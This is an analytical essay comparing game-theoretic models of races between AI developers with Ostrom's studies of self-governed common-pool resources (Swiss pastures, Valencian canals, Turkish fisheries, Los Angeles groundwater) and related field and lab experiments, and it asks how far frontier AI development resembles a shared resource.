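*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race in which developers can make promises and face penalties for breaking them. Two players race toward a large prize, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development. If a disaster occurs, an unsafe player loses everything it has won. When the risk of disaster is below about 33 percent, two unsafe players do better than two safe ones, because collecting the prize sooner makes up for the danger. Above 78 percent, players learn to develop safely without any rule. In between,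 both would be better off developing safely, but players who copy successful strategies drift toward unsafe development.

Han and colleagues compare punishing all unsafe development with letting players choose whether to promise to be safe and punishing only those who break the promise. Under both policies, punishment slows the offender down. Punishing all unsafe development can suppress risk-taking that benefits the players when the risk is low. Voluntary promises avoid this. In the middle range of risk, they also lead to less unsafe development than punishment alone when punishing does a lot of harm to the punisher. The results are similar whether the other player or an outside institution imposes the penalty.

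The promises work largely because they are conditional. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful players act safely only with a partner who has also promised, and they punish partners who cheat. They race against anyone who refuses to promise, so that person cannot exploit them. If punishment is too weak, some players promise and then cheat.

This is a weaker case against regulating everyone than it first appears. A disaster in the model wipes out the reckless player's winnings but does not harm the public, which is why a risk of nearly one in three can count as acceptable. If third parties could be hurt, unsafe development would be harmless to society in a narrower range of cases. It is also unclear how one AI company could slow down another that had broken its word. Han and colleagues mention damage to the offender's reputation and legal contracts, but enforcing a contract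 would again require a court.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study the kind of slowdown that Amodei has proposed. In their model, two profit-maximising firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a risk of disaster that ends all their profits. Pacing means keeping development level with safety research.

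The result depends on the level of risk. In one of the paper's examples, safety advances at half a firm's top speed, and a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own capability and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's. Racing is then half a unit faster than pacing. If both firms race, each gains 1 in profit growth from its own extra speed and loses 0.5 from its rival's, for a net gain of 0.5. If the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5, that gain outweighs the risk and pacing cannot last. Above 0.5, the firms would rather both pace. But a firm whose rival races regardless would lose the full 1 by slowing down, so it also races unless the rate is above 1. Between 0.5 and 1, both firms pacing and both firms racing are equilibria, meaning that neither firm gains by changing course alone.

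In that middle range, firms can sustain pacing with the same threat as before, to race forever once anyone departs from the agreement. Hidden progress weakens the threat because a firm that accelerates in secret keeps its lead after its rival finds out. Pacing is therefore sustainable only if the delay before discovery is short enough. Firms can sustain pacing despite any delay when the risk is very high, but transparency doesn't help when the risk is low, because they want to race anyway. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could make pacing easier by revealing progress before a model's release. They also assume that firms care only about profits, and note that concern for the wider damage would make pacing easier to sustain.

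In *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper that looks more directly at trust, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart and that only further development adds risk. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops past the point where it would stop if its rival's technology were frozen. A firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop as well. But if firms learn too slowly that a rival has stopped, there are equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes.

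In an extension of the model, each firm suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may either stop at once or race to disaster. When trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster news can backfire at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first, so both may wait. If the news becomes faster still, stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again.

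These results partly conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues, who found that ignorance was safest. In their model, teams learn how close the race is but cannot respond to each other afterwards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a firm can see what its rival does and change course. A transparency scheme for AI developers would probably both show them how close the race is and let them respond to each other. An evaluator who reported only whether a company had kept to the limit would reveal less about how close the race was than one who published test scores.

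### What the models cannot settle

All these results depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. *Agreements Have a Clock* acknowledges that it has no evidence to guide its values for the benefits of AI, and leaves them uncalibrated. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes two identical players and takes the speed of safety research as given, although companies can decide how much safety research to do. Askell and colleagues often treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

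Even with accurate payoffs, we could not always predict what companies will do. Where pacing and racing are both equilibria, the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other. A company is also not a single player, since its chief executive might want to hold back while its investors want to race, and the chief executive might be replaced.

Statements by company leaders don't settle which game they are in either. In January 2026 an interviewer at the World Economic Forum asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh report that he answered "I think so" and that Amodei said he would prefer that. A developer in an assurance game would say this, but one in a prisoner's dilemma would also have reason to, because it too prefers a general pause to a general race, even though it would gain still more if only the others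 paused. The two would act differently only once they were confident that their rivals had stopped.

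## Shared resources that their users governed themselves

A common-pool resource, such as a fishery, pasture or irrigation canal, is one that is hard to keep people out of and that has less left for others after each use. *Governing the Commons* (Ostrom, 1990) distinguishes the resource from the units people take out of it. Many boats can use a fishing ground at the same time, but only one can land any given fish. By contrast, one person's use of a weather forecast leaves just as much for everyone else. Users of a common-pool resource are therefore tempted to take too much and to leave the upkeep to others.

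Hardin's herdsmen shared a pasture "open to all", where nobody could turn anyone away. Ostrom objects that many real pastures belong to a known group with its own rules. Neighbours who meet every day can sometimes change the rules they face, unlike the suspects in a prisoner's dilemma. Ostrom accepts that some groups ruin what they share, and wants to know why others do not.

Ostrom also doubts that an outside authority will have the information it needs. Mistaken fines weaken any enforcer, as in the earlier game, and in her example they leave everyone worse off than having no enforcer. Two herders earn 10 each if both limit their herds and nothing if neither does. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Suppose an authority sets a fine of 2, but catches only 70 percent of overgrazers and wrongly fines 30 percent of those who comply. If one herder complies, the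 other can expect 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 from overgrazing and 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 from complying. If one overgrazes, the other can expect −1.4 from overgrazing and −1.6 from complying. Both therefore overgraze and get −1.4 each, instead of the 0 they would get without an enforcer. With this fine, the authority has to be right more than 75 percent of the time for complying to be the better choice.

Herders who use the same meadow every year probably know more about it, and about each other, than a distant official does. Ostrom's alternative is for the herders to negotiate their own limit, then choose and pay an arbitrator to enforce it. Either herder can refuse a bad contract, and the arrangement is worth having as long as each herder's share of the arbitrator's cost is less than 10.

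### A pasture and a river

The Swiss mountain village of Törbel has records of its common land going back to 1224. In 1483 its residents founded an association to regulate the summer pasture, the forests and the waste land. A rule from 1517 barred any citizen from sending more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed through the winter. Winter hay came from privately owned plots, so a family could not increase its share of the grazing just by buying more animals in the spring. An outsider who bought land in Törbel gained no right to graze the common pasture.

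A local official fined anyone who sent too many cows, and kept half the money. Cheating was hard to hide because the villagers had to count each family's cows anyway to work out its share of the summer's cheese. All citizens could vote on the village statutes, and the cattle owners met every year to elect officials. Families with more cows usually did more of the work on paths and corrals. Robert Netting, the anthropologist whose research Ostrom uses, found the winter rule still in force in the 1970s, more than 450 years after the villagers wrote it down.

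Farmers around Valencia, in eastern Spain, had a harder problem because water was scarce and its flow varied greatly from year to year. In 1435, 84 irrigators from two canals met in a monastery to approve formal rules for sharing and maintenance. Some customs they recorded were already centuries old. Ostrom estimates that farmers there have been meeting to govern their canals for at least 550 years, and probably for nearly 1,000.

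When water was low, farmers on a canal took turns in a fixed order. Each could take as much as his crops needed but could not waste any, and a farmer who failed to open his gate in time had to wait for the next round. The next farmer in line was usually waiting nearby and would notice if the one before him took water after his turn. Guards also patrolled the canals, paid to work for a syndic, an official the farmers elected from among those who farmed land on the same canal. In a severe drought, the syndic took more control and gave priority to the crops in greatest need.

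Disputes went to a water court, which met every Thursday outside the cathedral. The syndics served as its judges, but the syndic whose canal was involved stepped aside. The court heard cases without lawyers and ruled immediately, with other farmers looking on.

Detailed records of fines survive from Castellón, which had a similar system. Its officials imposed 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Guards brought about two-thirds of the cases and farmers the rest. Most fines were only a few pennies, and their size depended on the offence, economic conditions and probably what the farmer could afford. Ostrom estimates that about 1,000 irrigators each had 25 chances a year to steal water, or 25,000 chances in total. With about 200 recorded thefts, the rate was 0.8 percent. Even if guards and neighbours missed three of every four thefts, the true rate would have been only 3.2 percent.

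These penalties look far too small by the earlier calculation of fines, because a farmer whose crops were dying could gain much more than a few pennies by taking water out of turn. Ostrom argues that most farmers were willing to obey the rules as long as most of their neighbours did. Catching a thief returned the water to its proper use, damaged the thief's reputation and reassured everyone else that they were not foolish to comply. A heavy fine on a usually honest farmer in a desperate year might have caused lasting resentment.

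This also helps explain why users watch each other, even though each could leave the work to the rest. Farmers who watched their neighbours learned how many were complying, which they needed to know to decide whether to keep complying themselves. They could often do this with little effort while waiting for their own turn.

### A fishing lottery

Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, had about 100 fishers, most of them working in two- or three-person boats. In the early 1970s they fought over the best fishing spots, sometimes violently, and wasted time and fuel competing for them. Members of the local cooperative, which included about half the fishers, began to experiment with a lottery.

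The fishers arrived at their rules after more than a decade of trial and error. Each September they listed all licensed fishers, whether or not they belonged to the cooperative, and all usable fishing sites. They had spaced the sites so that nets at one did not block fish from reaching the next. Each fisher drew a starting site, then moved one site east each day from September to January and one site west each day from January to May. The directions mattered because the fish migrated past the sites. The daily moves kept anyone who drew a poor site from being stuck with it all season.

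The fishers enforced the arrangement themselves, so nobody had to pay a guard. A fisher assigned to a good site would almost certainly arrive early and find anyone who had taken it. He was prepared to defend the site physically, and the others would support him because they wanted the same protection when their turn came. The fishers dealt with the few violations at the local coffeehouse. They also deposited the signed list of sites with the mayor and the local police each year, which made the arrangement more official. Turkish law already gave cooperatives some authority over local arrangements.

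Ostrom argues that the central government could not have written these rules without sending staff to fish there for a long time. But Alanya's system was little more than a decade old when researchers described it, so it shows much less about durability than Törbel or Valencia.

### Groundwater near Los Angeles

The Los Angeles area provides better evidence of how users create a system, because Ostrom and a colleague attended meetings and interviewed participants while the changes were happening. Cities, companies and landowners pumped water from underground basins. This was cheaper than importing it, and the basins also stored water for periods of high demand. Excessive pumping lowered the water level for everyone and, near the coast, let in seawater that could eventually ruin a basin.

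California law encouraged water users to race each other to pump groundwater, because they could gain rights by pumping continuously, while anyone who held back might lose out to a rival. Nobody knew exactly how much water the others were taking or how much the basin could replace, so lawyers advised their clients to pump what they needed and defend their rights later.

In Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena pumped about as much as the other 30 producers combined. It tried to negotiate a voluntary cut, failed, and in 1937 sued the others. The court asked a state agency to investigate, at a cost of about $53,000. The agency found that the parties were pumping 29,400 acre-feet a year, although the basin could safely supply only 21,900. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)

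Before the lawsuit, the parties would have kept racing to pump if negotiations failed. Now a judge would decide who had to cut back, and conflicting legal doctrines made the ruling hard to predict. In Ostrom's simplified version, landowners pump 12,000 acre-feet and other users 18,000, and they must cut their total to 22,000. The landowners would get only 4,000 if the judge put the other users first, and the other users would get 10,000 if the judge put the landowners first. A proportional cut gives the landowners 8,800 and the others 13,200, which is much better for each than its worst result in court.

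All but two of the 32 parties agreed to a proportional cut within six months, and one of the holdouts joined later. The judge made the agreement binding on everyone in 1944 and appointed a watermaster to monitor it. The pumpers paid two-thirds of the watermaster's costs, and the state paid the rest. Pumpers could also sell or lease their rights to others who needed more water.

West Basin was harder because it had about 500 pumpers, and those near the coast would lose their wells long before those inland. The pumpers formed an association that shared technical studies and gave them a place to negotiate. A lawsuit began in 1945, and state investigators eventually recommended limiting pumping to 30,000 acre-feet. By 1952 the pumpers were taking 90,000, and even those who wanted a limit thought a two-thirds cut was impossible.

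They settled on a smaller cut in a contract that would take effect only when holders of 80 percent of the estimated rights had signed and the court had approved it. Holders of 82.5 percent had signed by November 1954. The contract was a conditional pledge like those game theorists have studied, except that it was backed by a court. One large company refused to sign but kept to its share anyway. The city of Hawthorne also refused, and pumped so much that it harmed nearby producers. By 1960 it was taking over 2,250 acre-feet a year more than its share under the contract, and it had saved at least $100,000 by doing so. A final judgment in 1961 bound Hawthorne too. The city appealed, lost, and then reduced its pumping.

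The process in West Basin took 16 years and cost about $3 million. Pumpers in neighbouring Central Basin learned from it, commissioned their own survey before going to court, and finished within four years for about $450,000.

Compliance was very high in all three basins. The watermaster could check and adjust every meter, and each year sent every pumper a report of how much all the others had taken. When the Moneta Water Company exceeded its limit, the watermaster described its behaviour over several pages of an annual report, and the company soon complied. Any rights-holder could also go to court, and this was necessary against some newcomers who pumped without buying rights.

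The final agreement in West Basin still allowed pumping of about 64,000 acre-feet a year, more than twice the recommended limit, so compliance alone would not have saved the basin. The pumpers therefore helped create a public district that could tax pumping. Voters approved it by about four to one in 1959, and it used the tax money to buy water for refilling the basins and for wells that inject fresh water along the coast to keep seawater out.

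Ostrom calls this arrangement polycentric because several independent bodies govern the basins, and no single regulator owns them or runs everything. The court protects rights, the watermaster measures pumping, the new district raises money and the county runs much of the refilling. The district can look for another supplier if one charges too much, and the pumpers can ask the court to replace the watermaster. Private associations of pumpers question the officials at regular meetings. The arrangement still depends heavily on public institutions.

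These groups needed guards, courts and fines, as Hobbes would have expected. But in Törbel and Valencia the users chose the officials who punished them, rather than answering to a power above them. Los Angeles is closer to Hobbes's view because, although the pumpers negotiated the limits, they probably could not have bound Hawthorne to them without a court.

### Where self-government failed

Two other Turkish fisheries failed to govern themselves as Alanya's did. At Bodrum, on the Aegean coast, small-boat fishers competed with trawlers and with charter boats serving tourists. The Bay of Izmir had many more fishers than Alanya, in separate groups that used different equipment. Neither place had rules that all the competing groups accepted. Nobody could limit the number of boats either, so good catches attracted more competitors until there was little extra profit left. Alanya's fishers could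 hold a lottery because they had a list of everyone entitled to take part and small boats that could all use the same sites.

At Kirindi Oya, a government irrigation project in southern Sri Lanka, farmers had little part in making the rules. Officials planned the system and decided how to distribute the water, but could not stop farmers from taking it out of turn. Ostrom argues that outside experts who design such systems for efficiency, without involving the irrigators, often get neither efficient use nor regular maintenance.

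A study of a federation of nine irrigation groups in the Philippines found that the upstream groups could give up some water without reducing their own harvest, which would let the downstream groups grow more. Yet the federation was good at mobilising workers to rebuild its dam, which floods damaged every year. None of the farmers who answered a survey complained that the distribution was unfair, and some of the downstream farmers also owned better-watered land elsewhere. The farmers cared less about dividing the water efficiently than about having a formula they had chosen and were willing to work for.

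Governments have also broken arrangements that worked. In parts of Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, villagers had long limited how much they took from local forests. When governments nationalised the forests, they replaced the villagers' rules with their own but hired too few foresters to enforce them, and some foresters were so badly paid that they took bribes. Because the villagers had lost the authority to exclude people and the governments did not do so effectively, forests that had belonged to a known group became open to almost anyone, which was the situation Hardin had described.

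Even in the Swiss Alps, overgrazing sometimes occurred where several villages shared a pasture and each had its own rules, but no common rules covered them all. Other groundwater basins in California also continued to have problems although their users lived under the same state government, so access to courts and technical help made a bargain possible but did not guarantee it.

### Eight design principles

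Ostrom first looked for specific rules that the long-lasting systems shared, but the rules varied too much. Valencia tied water to land, for example, while the nearby district of Alicante let farmers buy and sell water separately from land. She settled on eight broader features, which she called design principles.

| Principle | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | Buying land in Törbel did not give an outsider grazing rights |
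| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits suit the resource and match what users contribute | Alanya's boats changed direction with the migration of the fish |
| Collective choice | Most people bound by the rules can help change them | West Basin pumpers negotiated their own cuts |
| Monitoring | Those who check are users themselves or answer to them | Valencia's farmers watched each other and elected the guards' superior |
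| Graduated sanctions | Penalties start small and grow with repeated or serious breaches | Moneta faced publicity first, with a lawsuit in reserve |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Valencia's water court met every Thursday |
| Recognition of the right to organise | Outside governments do not prevent users from making rules | Alanya's mayor and police accepted the list of fishing sites |
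| Nested layers, for larger systems | Small groups manage local matters and larger bodies handle shared ones | Valencia's canals governed themselves, while their syndics jointly planned for low water |

The principles support one another. Users are more likely to write enforceable rules if they must enforce them themselves. They are also more willing to invest in a resource if outsiders cannot take the benefits. However, clear boundaries are not enough, because even a closed group can overuse the resource.

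Ostrom called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary. The principles also leave many details open. A group could satisfy the collective-choice principle by requiring either a majority or unanimity, but the two rules can have very different effects. When rising wages made communal labour more expensive in the Alps, villages that required unanimity adapted more slowly than those that did not.

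### Tests on larger samples

Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-Based Natural Resource Management*, examined 91 studies that had tested Ostrom's design principles, directly or indirectly. They searched academic databases, journals and a specialist library at Indiana University, then followed references to find more. They included only work published after Ostrom's book, so that the cases she had drawn the principles from would not count as evidence for them.

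They found that the evidence supported the principles well, but thought three of them combined separate ideas. Their version separates the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource, rules that suit local conditions from rules that match benefits to contributions, and monitoring of people from monitoring of the resource. The last distinction mattered for the Los Angeles pumpers, who knew that their own wells were falling long before they knew how much everyone else was pumping. Ostrom recommended the review in a 2011 talk, according to Resilience Alliance's *Revisiting Ostrom's Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*.

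The principles might work only in combination, which would be hard to see by testing them one at a time. Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, looked for such combinations in 69 cases of irrigation, fishing and forestry. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which records the conditions present in each case and identifies sets of conditions that accompany success. If guards helped only where boundaries were clear, for instance, the method could reveal that pattern even though guards alone made no consistent difference.

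Which principles mattered most depended on the resource. Clear limits on who could use it mattered more when the resource moved around, as tuna do. Monitoring mattered more when it stayed in one place, like a forest or the water in an irrigation system. But Baggio and colleagues found that two features were important for all three kinds of resource: rules that suited local conditions, and a fair match between what users put in and what they took out. Meeting seven of the eight principles is therefore not always better than meeting six.

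### Survivors and causes

Ostrom chose her long-lasting cases because they had lasted, which makes it hard to know whether the principles explain their success. For example, finding guards in all ten surviving villages would be weak evidence that guards help if ninety failed villages had guards too.

She does not claim that her sample is representative. She compares her approach to that of a biologist who studies a process in a simple organism where it is easy to see. Each of her cases involves 50 to 15,000 people who depend heavily on a renewable resource within one country. She excludes groups that could seriously harm outsiders, as well as cartels that could control prices. Her cases therefore provide little evidence about groups whose members could all benefit from a shared rule that harmed outsiders.

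The failures partly address this problem because they allow comparisons. Differences between the Turkish fisheries at Alanya and Bodrum help explain their different results. Los Angeles allows a comparison over time, because many of the same pumpers raced to pump water before the agreements and held back afterwards. Its records also show how the change happened, from the lawsuits and studies to the signed agreements and reduced pumping. The larger reviews reduce the risk that the pattern Ostrom found holds only in her favourite cases.

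But something else might have caused both the good rules and the success. In all of Ostrom's long-lasting cases, the population was stable and people expected their children to use the same resource. They also did not differ greatly in wealth, skills or ethnicity. Such people may find it easier to agree on sensible rules and to cooperate under almost any rules. Success could also have led to the good rules, since a village whose pasture is doing well can better afford guards and meetings.

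The larger samples do not remove these doubts. Reviewers depend on what earlier researchers chose to study and record, and a system that collapsed quickly may leave nobody to interview. Success is also hard to define, because a system can last for centuries and still treat people unfairly, and Törbel's rules protected the pasture partly by keeping newcomers out. To separate the effect of the rules from that of the people who choose them, researchers would have to give different rules to otherwise similar groups, which is much easier in an experiment than in a village.

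## Experiments comparing self-made rules with imposed ones

Experimenters can change one rule at a time, such as whether people sharing a resource may talk. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner used this method in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992) to test Hobbes's claim about promises. They compared groups that could only make agreements, groups that could only punish, and groups that could do both.

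### The token game

*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes experiments in which eight players sit at computers. In each round, every player receives the same number of tokens and divides them between a safe investment, which pays a fixed amount per token, and a shared pool. The pool pays well at first, but each token added lowers the return on all the others. Players keep their earnings, usually $15 to $25 for a session of about an hour.

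The group earns the most when it puts a total of 36 tokens in the pool. If each player considers only their own earnings, each puts in 8, for a total of 64, and the group gets only 39 percent of what it could have earned from the pool. These figures imply that when the group invests *X* tokens, its gain over the safe investment is proportional to *X*(72 − *X*), which is 1,296 when *X* is 36 and 512 when *X* is 64. Above 72 tokens, the group earns less than it would have by leaving the pool alone.

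The temptation to cheat depends on how many tokens players have. Suppose seven players keep to an agreement and invest 32 tokens between them, and the eighth has agreed to invest 4. The eighth player gains 144 by keeping the agreement (4 tokens at 36 each). A player with 10 tokens could instead invest them all and gain 300 (10 at 30 each). A player with 25 could invest 20 and gain 400 (20 at 20 each), which would cut the combined gain of the other seven from 1,152 to 640. Ostrom compares the 10-token and 25-token versions to farmers cutting a forest with handsaws and with chainsaws.

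### Promises and fines

The experimenters usually began with ten rounds in which nobody could talk, then changed the rules. The results below, from Ostrom's 2002 account, are for the 25-token version. The last column subtracts the fines and the fees that players paid to impose them.

| What players could do | Share of the maximum gain | After the cost of punishing |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor fine each other | 21% | No fines |
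| Talk once | 55% | No fines |
| Talk before every round | 73% | No fines |
| Fine each other, but not talk | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other under a system the experimenters imposed | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then fine each other under a system they had voted for | 93% | 90% |

*Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom 1998) reports −3 percent for players who could neither talk nor fine each other and 62 percent for those who talked before every round. By those figures, repeated talk did slightly worse than one talk with imposed fines, which yielded 69 percent after costs, but in the table it did slightly better. It is therefore unclear which works better. In both accounts, however, the groups that voted for fines did best, and fines without talk were not worth their cost.

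Players sat facing each other to discuss a plan, then returned to their computers and chose in private. They later learned how much the group had invested in total, but not who had invested it. In the 10-token version, talking before every round raised the yield from 34 percent to 99 percent. It should have made no difference if players cared only about money, because nobody enforced the agreements. Players in that version broke their agreements on only 19 of 368 occasions. With 25 tokens, they broke them 13 percent of the time, or 25 percent if they had talked only once.

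Ostrom reports that when another researcher, Moir, told players the best plan, they changed their behaviour for only one round, so working out the plan together may explain only part of the benefit of talking. Players who talked could also make promises and shame whoever broke them. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and complaints like this were often enough to make the unknown cheat return to the agreement. None of the groups threatened to end cooperation forever after a single breach.

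Fines without talk worked much less well. After each round, players could see what everyone had invested, listed by computer number, and could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone 10 to 80 cents. Players paid often, and more readily when the fee was low, though a purely selfish player would never pay, since the whole group benefits from the punishment but only the punisher bears the cost. They mostly fined people who had invested heavily in the pool. But some who had been fined took what Ostrom calls "blind revenge" on players who had invested little, suspecting them of imposing the fine. An industry body that let members punish each other could have the same problem if companies retaliated against those they suspected of reporting them.

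Later work also found talk more useful than fines. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, tested both in a related game and found that letting players punish each other did not increase cooperation, whether or not they could also talk. Agreements that nobody enforced were significantly more effective. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) describes another experiment, by Ostrom and researchers at Arizona State and Indiana universities, in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. As the headline suggests, talk did better than penalties there too. The benefit of adding fines to an agreement is therefore less certain than the benefit of the agreement itself.

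### When players chose the fines

The experimenters let players make their own rules by bringing back people who had already played with and without fines. Each group discussed how much to invest, whether to allow fines and how large they should be. Four of the six groups adopted a system of fines, ranging from 10 cents to $1. These four groups broke their agreements 4 percent of the time, and punishing cost them 3 percentage points of the possible gain, compared with 18 points for groups that had talked once and then used a system of fines imposed by the experimenters. The two groups that decided against fines broke their agreements 42 percent of the time and achieved 56 percent of the possible gain.

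The groups that voted for fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than it appears that people follow rules better when they have chosen them. The six groups given the choice, weighted equally, had an average yield of about 81 percent before the cost of punishment and 79 percent after it. The groups with imposed fines got 85 percent before costs and 67 percent after. By this measure, letting players choose did not raise the yield from the pool, but it considerably reduced the losses from punishment. Some of that reduction may have come from experience, since the players who chose had used fines before. A fairer test would impose one group's chosen rules on another group with the same experience.

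The self-governing groups also had a lot of help from the experimenters. Computers recorded every investment accurately and for free, and the experimenters deducted every fine from the players' earnings, so no player could hide an investment or refuse to pay. An industry body would have to arrange to monitor its members and collect fines itself, or ask a government to do so. The experiments therefore show that people will set and use penalties without being told to, but not that such penalties work without any authority behind them.

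### A weak rule in Colombian villages

*Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) studied a rule imposed entirely from outside. In 1998 the researchers recruited 112 people from rural areas of Colombia where many households relied on local forests. In each round, a group of eight villagers privately chose how many months, from 0 to 8, to spend gathering firewood. Gathering more earned a player more but damaged everyone's water supply, because cleared land erodes into the rivers. The group earned the most if each person chose one month. If everyone responded selfishly to the others, each would choose six months and earn about 24 percent as much.

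All 14 groups first played at least eight rounds without talking. Players chose a little over four months on average, which was more than was best for the group but less than predicted for purely selfish players. Nine groups could then talk for three minutes between rounds. The other five still could not talk and faced a new rule limiting everyone to one month. In each round, every player under this rule had a 1 in 16 chance of an audit, with a fine of 100 points for each month over the limit.

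The researchers deliberately made this enforcement too weak to make a selfish person comply, so that it would resemble what such villages actually get. Under their payoff formula, a villager whose neighbours all kept to one month would gain about 43 points by adding a second month and lose an average of only 6.25 in fines. With the same fine, audits would have had to catch violations about 43 percent of the time to remove the temptation. The rule should still have helped somewhat, by reducing a selfish villager's best choice from six months to five.

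At first it worked very well, and average gathering fell below two months. Then players found that breaking the rule was rarely costly and that others were breaking it too. The table gives average earnings per player per round, in points that the researchers exchanged for pesos:

| | Groups that got the rule | Groups that got to talk |
|---|---|---|
| All rounds before the change | 377 | 370 |
| All rounds after the change | 449 | 471 |
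| Last three rounds | 366 | About 26% more than the groups with the rule |

By the end, the groups with the rule were earning less than the 403 they had earned in the three rounds before it began. The groups that talked kept their gains to the end, but they still gathered 3.5 months of wood on average and fell well short of the best possible result.

Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the rule "crowded out" concern for others. Before the rule took effect, players gathered much less than would have been best for them individually, given what the others were doing. In four of the five groups with the rule, that restraint had almost disappeared by the last three rounds. A rule may lead people to consider the risk of being caught by an inspector instead of the wrong they do to their neighbours by taking too much.

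The fifth group did the opposite. Its members earned 641 points per round at the end, almost the maximum of 645, while the other four groups averaged 296. One exception among only five groups matters, and it shows that people sometimes keep to a rule even when the penalty is too weak to force them. The experiment also had no groups that carried on as before, so some of the decline could have happened without the rule. But that seems unlikely to explain much of the decline, since choices had been fairly stable before the change.

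The design of the audits may also have contributed. The other players saw who was audited but not whether that person had broken the rule or paid a fine, so honest players could not learn from an audit that cheats were being punished. Farmers in Valencia, by contrast, could watch their water court decide cases.

### Strong rules and discussed rules

The Colombian results show that a weakly enforced outside rule can do worse than letting group members talk to each other, but not that outside rules do worse in general. None of the groups faced frequent audits, and none could discuss the rule it had been given. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that local participation might prevent crowding out, and they oppose relying on incentives alone, not regulation itself.

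The evidence on stronger penalties is mixed. *Long- and short-term determinants of water user cooperation* (Amirova, Petrick and Djanibekov, 2019) cites a later field experiment by Cárdenas and other colleagues in which high penalties increased cooperation and low ones reduced it. This fits the idea that penalties must make cheating unprofitable, and that a token penalty may be worse than none.

However, Amirova and colleagues got a different result in an experiment with 235 farmers in Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan. Farmers decided how much of their budget to put into a common irrigation fund, which increased the water available to everyone. Talking to each other made them contribute more. Penalties that the researchers describe as strong made them contribute less, although this effect was statistically significant only in Kazakhstan. Farmers in the Uzbek area had managed water locally for centuries,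 whereas large-scale irrigation came to the Kazakh area only under Soviet rule. Yet the Kazakh farmers contributed more, so a long tradition of self-government does not seem to be necessary for cooperation.

These studies suggest that a government considering a limit on AI training should not announce a rule it cannot check, because companies that might have held back voluntarily may come to treat the fine as the price of exceeding the limit. They also suggest that the government should probably let the companies discuss the rule with each other and with the regulator, even if it keeps the final decision.

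### Higher stakes and unequal players

Players in the American experiments could lose at most a few dollars by trusting the wrong person. The stakes in Colombia were higher, since villagers earned about 7,900 pesos on average, slightly more than a day's minimum wage. But even that is very different from risking a company's lead. The American results suggest that temptation matters, because players broke their promises more often when they had 25 tokens than when they had 10.

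The players in each game also had the same number of tokens or months and the same payoffs, so an equal split was an obvious agreement. A company with ten times the computing power of another would probably not accept the same limit, and the two might disagree about what limit would be proportional. A player who feels ashamed can invest less in the next round, but a chief executive may need to persuade a board first.

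The players in these games bore all the costs of overuse themselves, so anything that increased a group's earnings counted as a success. Like Ostrom's field cases, the experiments provide little evidence about agreements that harm outsiders.

Most importantly, players in the token and firewood games started each round with the same endowments, however much anyone had taken before. A cheat might earn more money but could not use it to take over the pool or stop the others from punishing him. A group that made a mistake could talk about it and try again. In other games, the damage lasts. *Rules, games, and common-pool resources*, by Ostrom, Gardner and Walker, includes experiments in which the pool may be destroyed. In *The Social and Ecological Determinants of Common Pool Resource Sustainability*, the amount left in the pool depends on what players took in the previous round. A pool that regrew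 well did not ensure good management, which also depended on how many players were willing to follow a costly rule. But even these games are about losing a resource, whereas a developer that broke a limit might gain a lead that the others could never close.

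## How far frontier AI development resembles a shared resource

Ostrom's villagers and the players in the experiments shared something that each of them could use up. Frontier developers own their chips and models separately, so what they share is less obvious. Four things might pass the two tests for a common-pool resource.

| Candidate | Can a developer be kept out? | Does one developer's use leave less for the others? |
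|---|---|---|
| The world's tolerance for accidents | No | Yes, though often nobody notices until an accident happens |
| Public trust in the industry | No | Partly, since a scandal can also send customers to a rival |
| The time left to solve safety problems | No | Yes, if the developer is at or near the front |
| Pooled compute or data | Yes for compute; not for data once published | Yes for compute; no for data, which anyone can copy |

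Suppose five developers each run a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 4.9 percent. If the public would tolerate no more than 3 percent, three of these developers would use up almost the whole allowance. Unlike overfishing, which leads to smaller catches, excessive risk-taking may have no visible effect for years, and a run without accidents could even make the public more tolerant. Stern (2011), in *Design Principles for Global Commons*, uses the term "risk commons" for emerging technologies and concludes that Ostrom's principles largely apply to them but need some modification.

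Trust is a shared resource only to the extent that people judge the industry as a whole. If one company leaks its customers' conversations, some people will stop using AI and others will switch to a competitor, which gains from the leak.

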